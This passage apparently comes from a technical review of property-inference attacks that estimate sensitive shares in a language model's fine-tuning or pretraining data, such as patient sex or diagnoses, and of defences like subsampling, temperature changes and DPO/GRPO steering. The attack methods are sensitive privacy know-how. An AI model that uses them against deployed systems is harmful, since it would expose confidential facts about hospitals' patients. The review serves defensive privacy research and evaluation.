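The word-frequency results have a different weakness. The regression was trained on shadow models with shares of 20, 30, 40 per cent and so on, which included all three true shares. Regressions built from decision trees tend to return values close to those they were trained on, which probably helps to explain the error of exactly zero on all three Llama-1 models at 50 per cent. A true share of 34 per cent would have been a fairer test, and 4 per cent would have been outside the training range.

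### An estimate that did not move

The results for Llama-1 trained only on answers show most clearly how the generation attack fails. At a true share of 30 per cent, the error was 36.5 points. An estimate cannot be negative, so the attack must have returned about 66.5 per cent. The direction of the other errors is not stated, but if the attack also overestimated the share at 50 per cent, it returned 65.5 per cent. At 70 per cent, it returned either 68.5 or 71.5 per cent. The estimate therefore rose by about 2 or 5 points while the true share rose by 40.

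Before any fine-tuning, 64.2 per cent of the fictional patients Llama-1 generated were women. The attack mostly measured this tendency of the base model, as Huang and colleagues suspect. Its result at 30 per cent is only as informative as reading fewer than two records.

The error of 1.5 points at 70 per cent, one of the smallest in the table, is therefore luck. The true share happened to lie near the number that the attack would have returned anyway. About 64 per cent of the labelled patients in the unaltered ChatDoctor data are women, so anyone who had tested the attack only on that data would also have found a small error and mistaken it for evidence that the model leaked.

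Estimates for the other two models also hardly changed. Pythia's errors are consistent with estimates between about 73 and 80 per cent, above its base model's 67.7 per cent. Llama-3's are consistent with estimates around 55 per cent, below its base model's 62.6 per cent. Fine-tuning evidently changed how often these models wrote as women, but the change did not track the share of women in the data. For all three base models, the generation attack did worse on average than always answering 50 per cent.

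Word frequencies recovered some of the lost information. The attacker trained the shadow models on answers only, like the target, so they had the same distortion, and the regression could learn how the distorted output varied with the true share. The average error was about 8.5 points for Llama-1 and 8.8 for Llama-3, compared with 13.3 for the constant guess. For Pythia it was 13.1, which is no real improvement.

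Some of the words that the filter chose seem to reflect advice that doctors give more often to men. For Llama-3, "cigarette", "quit" and the blood-pressure drug "nifedipine" became more common as the share of men rose, which would make sense in a model that has learned only doctors' replies. But this pattern depends on which men and women visited the clinic, so an attacker whose own data covers male patients who smoke less would calibrate the regression wrongly. Some other chosen words, such as "particular", have no obvious connection with sex.

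### Three diagnoses, one of them badly wrong

Huang and colleagues ran only the black-box attacks for diagnoses, because they had no auxiliary data suitable for inferring several properties at once. They also ran the generation attack on the base models before fine-tuning, to see how much of its apparent success came from ordinary medical knowledge. The errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

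| Base model | Fine-tuning | Mental disorders (true share 5.1%) | Digestive disorders (12.7%) | Childbirth (10.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | none | 3.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama-1 | answers only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-1 | whole dialogue | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Pythia | none | 1.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Pythia | answers only | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Pythia | whole dialogue | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3 | none | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
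| Llama-3 | answers only | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 | whole dialogue | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Training on answers only protected diagnoses less than it protected sex, as one would expect, since doctors' replies also mention diagnoses. Huang and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the attack as consistently better than its baselines. For mental disorders, the attack's error on Pythia was the same with or without fine-tuning, so the attack got nothing from the training data. For digestive disorders, the estimate from Llama-1 trained on answers only was barely closer than the base model's. Asking Llama-1 directly for the digestive share gave an answer within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but this was surely luck, since asking Llama-3 the same question gave an answer more than 12 points off.

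The main failure was in estimating the share of childbirth records. Even for models trained on whole dialogues, the estimates were probably between 4 and 6 per cent, while the true share was 10.6 per cent. More samples would not have helped, because the estimates from the three Llama-1 models were all about 7 points off and differed from one another by only a fraction of a point.

The base models almost never wrote about childbirth. Llama-3 did so in only 0.3 per cent of its texts. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid pregnancy and abortion as sensitive topics, and that fine-tuning only partly undid this. That could be right for Llama-3, but it does not explain why Llama-1 and Pythia, which were released without even being trained to follow instructions, avoided the topic almost as completely. The generic openings may have steered all three models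 towards other complaints.

### When the attacker does not know the base model

A company need not disclose which model it fine-tuned, so an attacker may not know the model's architecture. However, according to *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022), most studies of classifiers assume that the attacker and the victim use the same architecture.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the attack needs shadow models built on the target's base model by training shadow models on Llama-3 and attacking Llama-1. With whole-dialogue training, the mismatch made little difference. Both base models had learned to imitate the same conversations, and the frequency of words like "his" and "her" in either model's output follows the share of women in its fine-tuning data. With answers-only training, the errors at true shares of 30 and 70 per cent rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20. Always guessing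 50 per cent would do about as well, so the attack had stopped working.

The generation attack avoids this problem because it uses no shadow models. The attacker must know roughly what the fine-tuning data are about to write a suitable opening, but can probably find that out too. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small 2026 model, on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane then gave each fine-tuned model 200 neutral requests and trained a classifier to recognise the domain from the replies alone.

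The classifier identified the right domain for 64 per cent of unseen datasets, against 20 per cent by chance. There were only 36 fine-tuned models, and the confidence interval runs from 42 to 86 per cent. Identifying a domain is also a much coarser result than estimating the share of sensitive records, and the five domains were chosen to be very different. Still, Rane shows that even neutral requests can reveal traces of the fine-tuning data.

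### Newer tests

In 2026 Huang and colleagues repeated both attacks on Llama-1 and ChatDoctor before studying countermeasures, and got similar results. With whole-dialogue training, the average error was 3.5 points for the generation attack and 3.3 for the word-frequency attack. With answers-only training, the errors were 18.1 and 10.0 points. They also tried four differently worded openings on the whole-dialogue models and got average errors between 2.6 and 7.2 points, so the leak does not depend on one particular phrase.

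The results on a newer model were less impressive. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculations based on patients' notes. The attacks estimated the share of records that involved CKD-EPI, a standard equation for kidney function. The true shares were 3, 5 and 7 per cent. With whole-dialogue training, the generation attack was off by 1.0 percentage point on average and the word-frequency attack by 0.9, only a little better than the 1.3 points that would result from always answering 5 per cent.

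The narrow range of shares makes it hard for any attack to stand out here. Most of the generation attack's error probably came from a mismatch between the model's output and its training data, since the standard error with 3,000 texts is only about 0.4 percentage points.

With answers-only training, the word-frequency attack again had an error of 0.9 points, while the generation attack was off by 21. The model used the kidney equation in roughly a quarter of its texts. Huang and colleagues had noticed that it otherwise tended to calculate body mass index and had told it not to, so the count may reflect which formula the model used as a substitute, and it is very little evidence about the training set.

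Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from outside medicine. They could still recover proportions from differentially private text, including political tweets that Llama-3.1-8B wrote after fine-tuning on 3,000 real ones. They used the same label-and-count method to estimate properties such as the share of tweets about abortion or with a negative tone. They did the labelling with open models of 4 to 8 billion weights, so it does not need a top commercial model. In their scenario, however, the owner publishes the generated text for anyone to analyse, whereas an attacker on a chat service has to get the model to produce it.

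### How far the results carry over

Getting a commercial assistant to produce such text could be harder than it was in PropInfer, where the generation attack has the model continue a patient's message. Chat products normally mark where the user's message ends and have the model write only the reply, and many add system prompts and filters. Huang and colleagues did not test these conditions or models much larger than 8 billion parameters. Larger models might reproduce the proportions of their fine-tuning data more closely, or they might retain more of the patterns from earlier training.

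The data were also unusually clean, because Huang and colleagues had removed every conversation from the sex experiments that did not clearly indicate the patient's sex. In a real hospital's files, many messages would not indicate it, and the attacker would have to assume that women and men reveal their sex equally often. GPT-4o also labelled both the training data and the generated texts, so any systematic mistakes partly cancelled out. A hospital might count HIV cases from laboratory results while an attacker counts mentions of HIV in conversation, so their figures could differ even if the model copied its data perfectly.

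The closest evidence for a share as low as 4 per cent is the result for mental disorders, where the errors after whole-dialogue training were between 0.6 and 1.9 points. If the errors for HIV were similar, an outsider could tell a share of 4 per cent from one of 14 per cent, but not from one of 5 per cent. But the errors for HIV might be more like those for childbirth. If the base model tends not to write about HIV, a hospital with a true share of 14 per cent could easily look like one with 5 per cent.

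## Hiding the make-up of fine-tuning data

An owner who wants to hide what share of the fine-tuning data is of a certain kind can change the data, change how the software samples the model's output, or train the model further until its output shows a different share. Huang and colleagues tried all three approaches on the same datasets in their 2026 paper, so the results can be compared directly. Differential privacy helps little because it protects single records and leaves proportions almost intact.

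### Removing records before training

In subsampling, the owner deletes records until a group's share of the data matches a figure that outsiders would have guessed. If 1,950 of 6,500 conversations (30 per cent) come from women, deleting 2,600 of the men's conversations leaves 3,900, half of them from women. A model trained on the remainder can't reveal the original 30 per cent directly, because its training data had a different ratio.

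The deletion has to be selective, because a random half of a dataset has almost the same proportions as the whole. When Wang and colleagues released a random half, an attacker who labelled and counted the texts still estimated the full dataset's proportions with an error near zero.

Subsampling worked well on classifiers. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* measured how often an attacker could tell whether a model's training data had been balanced, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Subsampling cut the attacker's average accuracy from 82 to 57 per cent for models trained on census records, from 85 to 54 per cent for faces, and from almost 100 to 59 per cent for X-rays of hands. The models' task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But for the X-rays, resampling shifted precision by as much as 20 per cent, in opposite directions for different groups, so some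 groups fared worse than the overall figure suggests.

How much data the owner loses depends on which group is too large. Suppose the fictional hospital has 260 HIV conversations among its 6,500 and wants to match a regional rate of 0.4 per cent. It would have to delete about 235 of the 260, and its assistant would learn very little about HIV. A hospital with too few HIV cases would have to delete other records instead. In a set of 3,000 records, raising a group's share from 3 to 5 per cent means deleting 1,200 records from outside the group, whereas lowering it from 7 to 5 per cent means deleting only about 63 from within it.

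The size of the remaining dataset can also help an attacker infer the original proportions. If an attacker learns that the hospital collected 6,500 conversations and trained on a balanced 3,900, then the smaller group had 1,950 members, and the original share of women was either 30 or 70 per cent. An attacker who holds some of the original records could also test which ones survived the deletion, but according to *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, this is unlikely to work without much better membership inference.

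### Changing the temperature

A model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature. A value below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a value above 1 spreads it more evenly. Changing T requires no extra training, and the owner can do it at any time. Huang and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper on Llama-3 models trained on whole dialogues. The table shows the generation attack's average estimate of the share of women, in per cent.

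| True share | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (no defence) | T = 1.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.0 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.9 |
| 50 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| 70 | 86.9 | 69.6 | 64.5 | 68.7 |

The estimates moved away from the truth but stayed in the right order at every temperature, and lowering the temperature spread them further apart. This would be expected if a few words determine the patient's sex. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling, so odds of 30 to 70 become 9 to 49, and 30 per cent falls to about 16 per cent. An attacker who knows the temperature can correct for this. One who doesn't would still do better on these averages, which are 7 to 11 points from the truth, than by always answering 50 per cent, which is 13.3 points off.

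Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may fail if the attacker knows the default temperature or has the model's weights. It also fails on any service that lets users set the temperature.

### Steering the output after training

The newer defences use the same methods that developers use to make models polite or cautious. The model's owner leaves the training data unchanged and trains the finished model further until the fictional patients it generates match a chosen ratio, such as 50 per cent women. The owner needs to be able to train the model but doesn't need the original records.

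Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Huang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write patients' messages, labelled each patient's sex and discarded the unclear cases. If the model wrote too few women, they marked texts about women as preferred and texts about men as rejected. If it wrote too many, they did the reverse. Training then lowers the loss

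L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred text, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before DPO began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to where it started, than the rejected one. Nothing in the formula mentions the chosen ratio, so training can overshoot it. Huang and colleagues therefore saved several versions and kept the one whose output came closest.

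Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, checks the ratio as it goes. In each round the model writes a batch of texts, and the software calculates the current share r among those with a clear label. With a chosen ratio r* and a margin m, the reward for a clear text o is

R(o) = P(o) if r < r* − m,
R(o) = 1 − P(o) if r > r* + m,
R(o) = 0 otherwise,

where P(o) is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. Unclear texts always get 0. The reward therefore favours women while there are too few and men once there are too many, and training ends when r is within the margin.

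For ChatDoctor, the batch size was 500 texts, the chosen ratio was 50 per cent and the margin was 3 points. Suppose that 400 of the 500 texts are clear and 120 of those are about women. Women's share of the clear texts is then 30 per cent, below the lower limit of 47, so those 120 texts get a reward of 1 and the other 380 get 0. GRPO subtracts the batch average, 0.24, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. This gives each of the 120 texts a weight of about +1.8 and every other text about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the positively weighted texts more likely and those in the rest less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for diverging from the original model keep the update small. The model then writes 500 new texts and the calculation repeats.

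Because this procedure never rewards unclear texts, it may also push the model towards writing about patients whose sex is obvious. The stopping rule is also somewhat loose. With 400 clear texts, a model whose true rate of writing about women is 45 per cent has about a one in five chance of falling within the margin in any given round.

Both methods need little compute by the standards of model training. DPO took less than half an hour on two graphics cards, and GRPO typically took two to five hours on four.

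### Results on two datasets

The trials used the same models as the attacks, which were Llama-1 models trained on ChatDoctor and Qwen-2.5 models trained on MedCalc-Bench. The defender always aimed for the middle of the three true shares, which was 50 per cent women for ChatDoctor and 5 per cent kidney-equation records for MedCalc-Bench. Each cell in the middle columns gives the average error, in percentage points, of the generation attack and then of the word-frequency attack. A larger error means a less successful attack.

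| Defence | ChatDoctor, whole dialogue | ChatDoctor, answers only | MedCalc, whole dialogue | MedCalc, answers only | MedCalc accuracy, whole dialogue / answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 / 3.3 | 18.1 / 10.0 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 20.8 / 0.9 | 37.4% / 37.0% |
| Subsampling | 13.9 / 13.4 | 18.5 / 21.0 | 1.5 / 1.6 | 20.7 / 2.2 | 34.9% / 33.9% |
| Temperature | 9.2 / 28.9 | 13.0 / 17.8 | 2.6 / 1.1 | 6.5 / 1.5 | 30.9% / 31.7% |
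| DPO | 17.4 / 6.9 | 14.8 / 13.9 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 1.8 | 36.8% / 38.4% |
| GRPO | 13.6 / 8.2 | 15.0 / 28.8 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 37.0% / 37.7% |
| Always guessing the middle value | 13.0 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |

The first column of results matters most because it covers the models that clearly leaked. On these models, all four defences made the generation attack much less accurate. But DPO and GRPO raised the word-frequency attack's error to only 6.9 and 8.2 points, so it was still far more accurate than guessing. Only subsampling reduced both attacks to the accuracy of a guess.

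Huang and colleagues had expected steering to disrupt word frequencies too. If a word appears in a fraction a of the texts about women and b of those about men, it appears in a fraction

μ = r · a + (1 − r) · b

of all texts. If a and b stay the same, moving r to 50 per cent gives every word the frequency it would have in the output of a balanced model. The word-frequency attack should then have returned about 50 per cent every time, with an error of about 13 points. It did much better, so a and b probably still depend on the training data. Two models that both write about women half the time can still describe them differently.

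The MedCalc results are much weaker evidence, because with whole-dialogue training there was hardly any leak to stop. With answers-only training, GRPO cut the generation attack's error from 20.8 to 2.0 points, because the model now writes about the kidney equation roughly 5 per cent of the time whatever its training data contained, and all the true shares were close to 5 per cent. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that the attacker learns more about the training data.

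MedCalc is a useful test of how much accuracy each defence loses. Fine-tuning had raised Qwen's accuracy on the test questions from 17 to 37 per cent, and DPO and GRPO preserved almost all of that gain. Temperature lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and subsampling lowered it by about 3, a relative loss of 7 or 8 per cent. Huang and colleagues report a loss of more than 15 per cent for both of these older methods, but their figures support that only for temperature with whole-dialogue training. Accuracy also varied by several points between models with the same defence, so the loss from subsampling is uncertain.

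The ChatDoctor score measured how closely the model's replies resembled real doctors' replies in meaning. DPO and GRPO barely changed it, but the base model scored 0.846 without any ChatDoctor training, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 0.841. Because the score doesn't detect what fine-tuning added, it can't show that a defence preserved it.

### Judging a defence by the attack it was tuned on

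Huang and colleagues steered the models using the same openings and the same label-and-count estimate that the generation attack uses. They also used that estimate to choose which version of each DPO model to keep. The generation attack is therefore almost certain to have a large error, so the word-frequency attack is the fairer test.

An earlier defence had the same weakness. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) tried to remove a property from classifiers after training. The researchers trained an attacking classifier to infer the property from a model's weights with at least 99 per cent accuracy, then adjusted those weights until the attacker's output was an even split. Task accuracy fell by less than one point on average. But a second attacker, trained separately on other shadow models, could still identify the property in most of the adjusted digit-recognition models.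 Stock and colleagues conjecture that changes made after training may never give general protection, because the property is spread throughout the weights.

Huang and colleagues tested whether steering carries over to four openings that they had not used in training, using the ChatDoctor models trained on whole dialogues. The generation attack's average error was 4.2 points with no defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. GRPO did worst on an opening that differed more in form from the originals, where it raised the error only from 2.6 to 4.6 points. An attacker who varies the wording can therefore undo much of GRPO's protection, and might notice the defence because the share of women would change from one opening to another.

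DPO held up better, but it may have overshot. On the original openings, its estimates were on average 4.3 points from 50 per cent and 17.4 points from the true share. If every estimate had been 50, the average distance from the true share would have been 13.3 points. The other 4 points must come from estimates on the opposite side of 50 from the true share, or from models whose true share was 50. After DPO, models trained on 30 per cent women seem to have tended to write slightly more women than men, and models trained on 70 per cent women slightly fewer.

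The word counts on the new openings show the same pattern. Before the defence, "his" became rarer as the true share of women rose, with a correlation of −0.93. After DPO, the correlation was +0.54. For "female" it went from +0.80 to −0.45, while for "her" it stayed at about +0.90. A reversed correlation misleads an attacker who doesn't know it has reversed, but one who does can still learn about the share of women from it.

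### Attackers who copy the defence

An attacker could learn about such a reversal by applying the same defence to its own shadow models. Huang and colleagues' word-frequency attacker used ordinary fine-tuning for its shadow models instead, so some of the protection may come from the mismatch between them and the defended model.

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* trained classifiers on census records with differential privacy. At ε = 1, the accuracy of an attacker with ordinary shadow models fell from 82.5 to 69.3 per cent. When the attacker trained its shadow models with the same privacy settings, accuracy rose to 86.4 per cent, higher than with no defence. With matching settings at ε = 0.12, it reached 91.5 per cent. Organisations often publish their privacy settings, so an attacker could realistically copy them.

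An attacker would find it harder to copy a DPO or GRPO defence exactly, because it depends on the chosen ratio, the openings and when training stopped. But a public prior is an obvious choice of ratio, and an attacker with grey-box access already knows much of the rest. Copying the defence would help less against subsampling, because the attacker's balanced shadow models would look much alike whatever share they started from.

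### Choosing what to hide

All of these defences except temperature require the owner to choose in advance which property to hide. A hospital that balances women and men in its data has not hidden its share of HIV patients. Huang and colleagues tried steering the shares of two diagnoses at once, aiming for 5 per cent each. For digestive disorders, which had a true share of 12.7 per cent, the attack's error rose from 0.8 percentage points to 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. For mental disorders, which had a true share of 5.1 per cent, almost exactly the target, the error fell from 2.9 points to 0.6 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO. Digestive disorders were still the more common of the two in the output. All three models had the same training shares, so the trial can't show whether their output would still change with those shares.

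Linked attributes such as age can still reveal a hidden share, so Wang and colleagues designed their rewriting method, QuanText, to alter those attributes along with the secret one. In tests on tweets, the counting attack's error rose from about 1 point at QuanText's weakest setting to about 10 at its strongest. A combined score for how closely the rewritten text resembled the original fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

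QuanText protects text that an owner publishes, but a hospital could in principle fine-tune its assistant on the rewritten conversations. The theoretical guarantee would carry over to the model as far as the guarantee's assumptions hold. A bigger worry is that changing a patient's sex or diagnosis to meet a quota could produce a conversation no doctor would have had. The score measures only resemblance, so it can't show whether the advice is still correct.

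Huang and colleagues concede that someone could use steering to obscure facts that should be transparent, such as demographic bias in the training data, though they believe the benefits outweigh this risk. An auditor who sampled a steered assistant would see equal numbers of women and men among the patients it invents, even if the hospital had trained it mostly on conversations with men. Steering doesn't add women's conversations to the training data, so the assistant could still give women worse advice.

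## Recovering the pretraining mix of models with published recipes

Researchers can also estimate a model's pretraining mix by sampling its output and counting the kinds of text in it. These estimates are harder to test than estimates of fine-tuning data, because researchers can repeat a short fine-tuning run on several known mixtures, but nobody repeats the pretraining of a large model for every mixture of interest. They therefore rely mostly on models whose developers have published the recipe. Each of these models provides only one known mix to check an estimate against, and many of the recipes are similar.

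Luo and colleagues presented the largest test so far at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They call their method LLMSurgeon. Their benchmark, LLMScan, consists of eight open models with 1 to 65 billion weights.

### Undoing the classifier's mistakes

LLMSurgeon starts from a fixed list of domains. For general-purpose models, Luo and colleagues used six: web pages, code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They took 5,000 documents from each domain of a public corpus and trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to estimate the probability that a text belongs to each domain.

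They then measured the classifier's mistakes by running it on other documents whose domains they knew. This produced a confusion matrix, C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the average probability the classifier gives to domain j for text from domain i. For a perfect classifier, C would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Next, the model under examination writes many texts from neutral prompts, which suggest no subject. The classifier's average probabilities over these texts form a list of observed shares, p̄. If πᵢ is the real share of domain i in the output, then

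p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ,

because each domain contributes its own row of C in proportion to its share. LLMSurgeon looks for the π that makes ‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖² as small as possible, with no negative entries and a sum of one.

Suppose there are only two domains, web text and code, and

C = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]].

If 90 per cent of the output is web text, the observed web share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for code. Solving 0.83 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) for the true web share π gives 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9, which matches the original 90/10 split.

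Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies errors. If chance moves the observed web share from 83 to 84 per cent, the estimate rises by 1.4 points. If the classifier gave "web" a probability of 0.55 for web text and 0.45 for code, the divisor would be 0.1, and the same one-point error would move the estimate by 10 points. The method therefore depends on domains that a classifier can tell apart. Even a perfect correction recovers only the output shares π, not the training shares α.

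### Scores on LLMScan

Luo and colleagues score an estimate by its overlap with the published recipe,

1 − ½ Σ |αₖ − π̂ₖ|,

which is 100 per cent for a perfect match. The table gives the overlap in per cent. "Raw counts" are the classifier's averages without the correction, and the last column is the score for answering with equal shares for every domain, worked out from the published recipes.

| Model | Domains | LLMSurgeon | Raw counts | Best membership method | Equal shares |
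|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 40.1 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 6 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 46.5 | 35.1 |
| Amber | 6 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | 61.9 | – | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 63.2 | – | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 66.0 | – | 52.9 | 52.3 |
| StarCoder | 87 | 30.4 | 26.5 | 27.5 | – |

Equal shares is a weak baseline for judging the scores of 94 and 95 per cent, because the corpus is widely known to be mostly web pages. A better baseline is another developer's published recipe, which anyone could copy without querying the model. LLaMA's recipe overlaps with OLMo-1B's by 91 per cent and with Amber's by 81 per cent. LLMSurgeon scores about four points higher than the copied recipe on OLMo-1B but lower on Amber, where it put code at 42 per cent instead of 23. LLMScan does not include a baseline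 of this kind.

The overlap score also hides large relative errors on small domains. LLaMA's recipe has 2.5 per cent each from arXiv and Stack Exchange, but LLMSurgeon estimated both at below 0.1 per cent. For OLMo-1B, it estimated Wikipedia at 2 per cent, when the true figure was 0.1 per cent. These errors lower the score by only a few points, but they would matter a great deal to an auditor investigating a rare source.

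Most of the accuracy comes from a good classifier and a suitable prompt. The correction adds only one to two points for the general-purpose models and four for StarCoder. Training the classifier on 1,000 documents per domain instead of 5,000 changed the scores by similar amounts, and for OLMo-1B the smaller set gave a slightly better score.

With 17 domains, the errors are large enough to mislead. The models in this group trained on the Pile, an open corpus of books, papers, code and web text. For Pythia-12B, the estimated share of web pages was 49 per cent when the true share was 34, and the estimate for full-text medical papers was 5 per cent when the true share was 17. The estimate for summaries of grants from the US National Institutes of Health was 7.5 per cent, more than twenty times their true share.

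More sampling would probably not have helped much, because the errors for GPT-Neo and Pythia-2.8B were mostly the same. The two models share a recipe, and their estimated mixtures overlap by 82 per cent, far more than either overlaps with the true mixture. One possible cause of the errors is that Luo and colleagues left five of the Pile's sources out of their list because of copyright, although the models had trained on them. Any text in the style of those sources had to be assigned to another category.

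StarCoder, a model for writing programs, is the hardest case because the classifier has to tell 87 programming languages apart. LLMSurgeon estimated Java and JavaScript at zero, though together they make up 23 per cent of the recipe, and Python at 27 per cent instead of 9. The estimated shares had almost no correlation with the true ones. The average error was 1.8 percentage points per language. Estimating zero for every language would have given a smaller error, because the average share is only 1.1 points. Luo and colleagues nevertheless find the 1.8-point average somewhat reassuring.

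### Mixtures outside the benchmark

Luo and colleagues also fixed all their settings and applied the method to a later model, OLMo-3. The method scored 86 per cent, and its estimate for web text was within two percentage points of the true share. Simply using LLaMA's recipe as the estimate would have scored higher, at 89 per cent.

In a more demanding test, the researchers trained three GPT-2 models on mixtures they chose themselves. LLMSurgeon scored 88 per cent on a mixture that was three-quarters web text, 76 on a fairly even one and 50 on one that was 70 per cent books. Guessing equal shares would have scored 83 on the even mixture. The failure on the book-heavy mixture is the most important result, because an outsider gains most from such a method when the recipe is unusual.

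The estimates were more accurate for a single distinctive kind of text. Luo and colleagues replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of a GPT-2 model's training text with prompts from a collection used to study toxic language, and added "toxic" to the list of domains. The estimated toxic shares were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent, which rise with the true share and are only two or three points too high. But the results include no model trained without the toxic text, so it isn't clear whether the estimate for such a model would also have been 2 or 3 per cent. An error of that size could make up more than a third of the estimate when the true share is 5 per cent.

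### Why membership tests add up to so little

A more obvious approach is to run a membership test on documents from every domain and count the positives. Luo and colleagues tried eleven such methods, and none came close to LLMSurgeon on the six-domain models. They blame accumulated errors, but the way they added up the results also creates a more basic problem. They tested 5,000 documents from each domain and took each domain's share of all the positives as its share of the corpus. If the test were perfect and the model had trained on every one of these documents, each domain would have 5,000 positives, and the estimate would be one-sixth for each, whatever the recipe. Counting positives measures what fraction of a domain the model has seen, not how big the domain is. The scores fit this explanation. On LLaMA-7B, five of the eleven methods scored between 34.8 and 35.2 per cent, and an estimate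 of equal shares would score 35.1.

Membership evidence can do better than that on fine-tuning data. *WARP* includes a baseline that measures how much a model's loss on each sample fell during fine-tuning, then counts the samples in each domain whose loss fell by more than a threshold. Domains with more training examples tend to show larger falls, so the counts carry information about domain size. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, the average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. For GPT-2 it was 14.1, hardly better than guessing.

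### Whether generated text looks like its source

LLMSurgeon measures the classifier's error rates on real documents and uses them to correct the counts of generated documents in each domain. The correction is valid only if the classifier makes the same errors, at the same rates, on generated text as on real text from the same domain, such as code. Statisticians call the underlying assumption label shift, which means that the proportions of the domains may change but the distribution of text within each domain does not.

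The best direct evidence that text can be traced to its source dataset comes from Mansour and Heckel's *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024). They tested whether a classifier could tell apart public datasets that all come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and differ mainly in how their makers filtered and formatted the text. The classifier identified the right dataset for 75 per cent of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In distinguishing C4 from FineWeb, it was right about 88 per cent of the time, while two machine learning researchers were right 63 per cent of the time.

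Mansour and Heckel found that these traces, which they call fingerprints, survive training. They generated 8,192 texts from each of three base models, each pretrained on a different one of these web datasets. A classifier trained only on the original datasets assigned 89.2 per cent of the generated texts to the correct dataset, almost matching its 89.8 per cent accuracy on original texts.

They then used the fingerprints to estimate mixtures, well over a year before LLMSurgeon and without correcting for classification errors. They tested two models with 1.3 billion weights each, one trained on four sources and the other on seven. They generated 2,048 texts, each from a single random token, classified them by source, and counted the labels. The estimates were close to the true shares for most sources. As a check, they classified the first model's output with all seven sources as options. The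 classifier labelled almost none of it as arXiv or Stack Exchange, which that model had never seen, but it labelled some ordinary Common Crawl text as C4.

Luo and colleagues had the same trouble with these two sources on a larger scale. When they listed C4 and Common Crawl separately, the score for LLaMA-7B fell from 95 to 42 per cent. They concluded that the two are the same kind of text and merged them. That can't fully explain the drop, because a classifier that Mansour and Heckel trained on six sources, including both of these, was right 98 per cent of the time. If C4 and Common Crawl were indistinguishable, no classifier could have scored above about 83 per cent on equal numbers of texts from each source. Mansour and Heckel used far more training text, 160 million tokens per source in their mixture experiments, so a stronger classifier would probably have partly corrected the LLaMA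 estimate. But their own classifier still confused the two sources in generated text, which suggests that models do not reproduce the finest differences between sources.

### From the output back to the training data

None of this closes the gap between π and α. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, tried to close it with a data mixing law. This is an empirical formula for how a model's loss on domain i depends on the training shares,

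Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ αⱼ),

with constants c, k and t that have to come from experiments. Their idea is to work out each domain's loss from its share of the output, γᵢ, and then solve the formula for α.

The first step, which sets γᵢ equal to exp(−Lᵢ), is doubtful because the exponential of minus a text's total loss is the probability of that one text. For 100 tokens with a loss of 2 each, this is exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. A domain's share is the sum of these probabilities over all its texts, so it also depends on how many different texts there are.

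Liang and colleagues never tested the formula because nobody had measured its constants for a large language model, which would require many pretraining runs on different mixtures. Instead, they used raw counts from 100,000 texts from MAP-NEO 7B, an open model with a documented recipe. The counts were about right for web pages and code, which make up much of the corpus, but wrong for the other categories. They attribute the errors to the classifier and the quality of the samples, some of which were jumbles of web formatting. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* reviews this method and the tokenizer method and finds that both still have serious limitations in accuracy and practical use.

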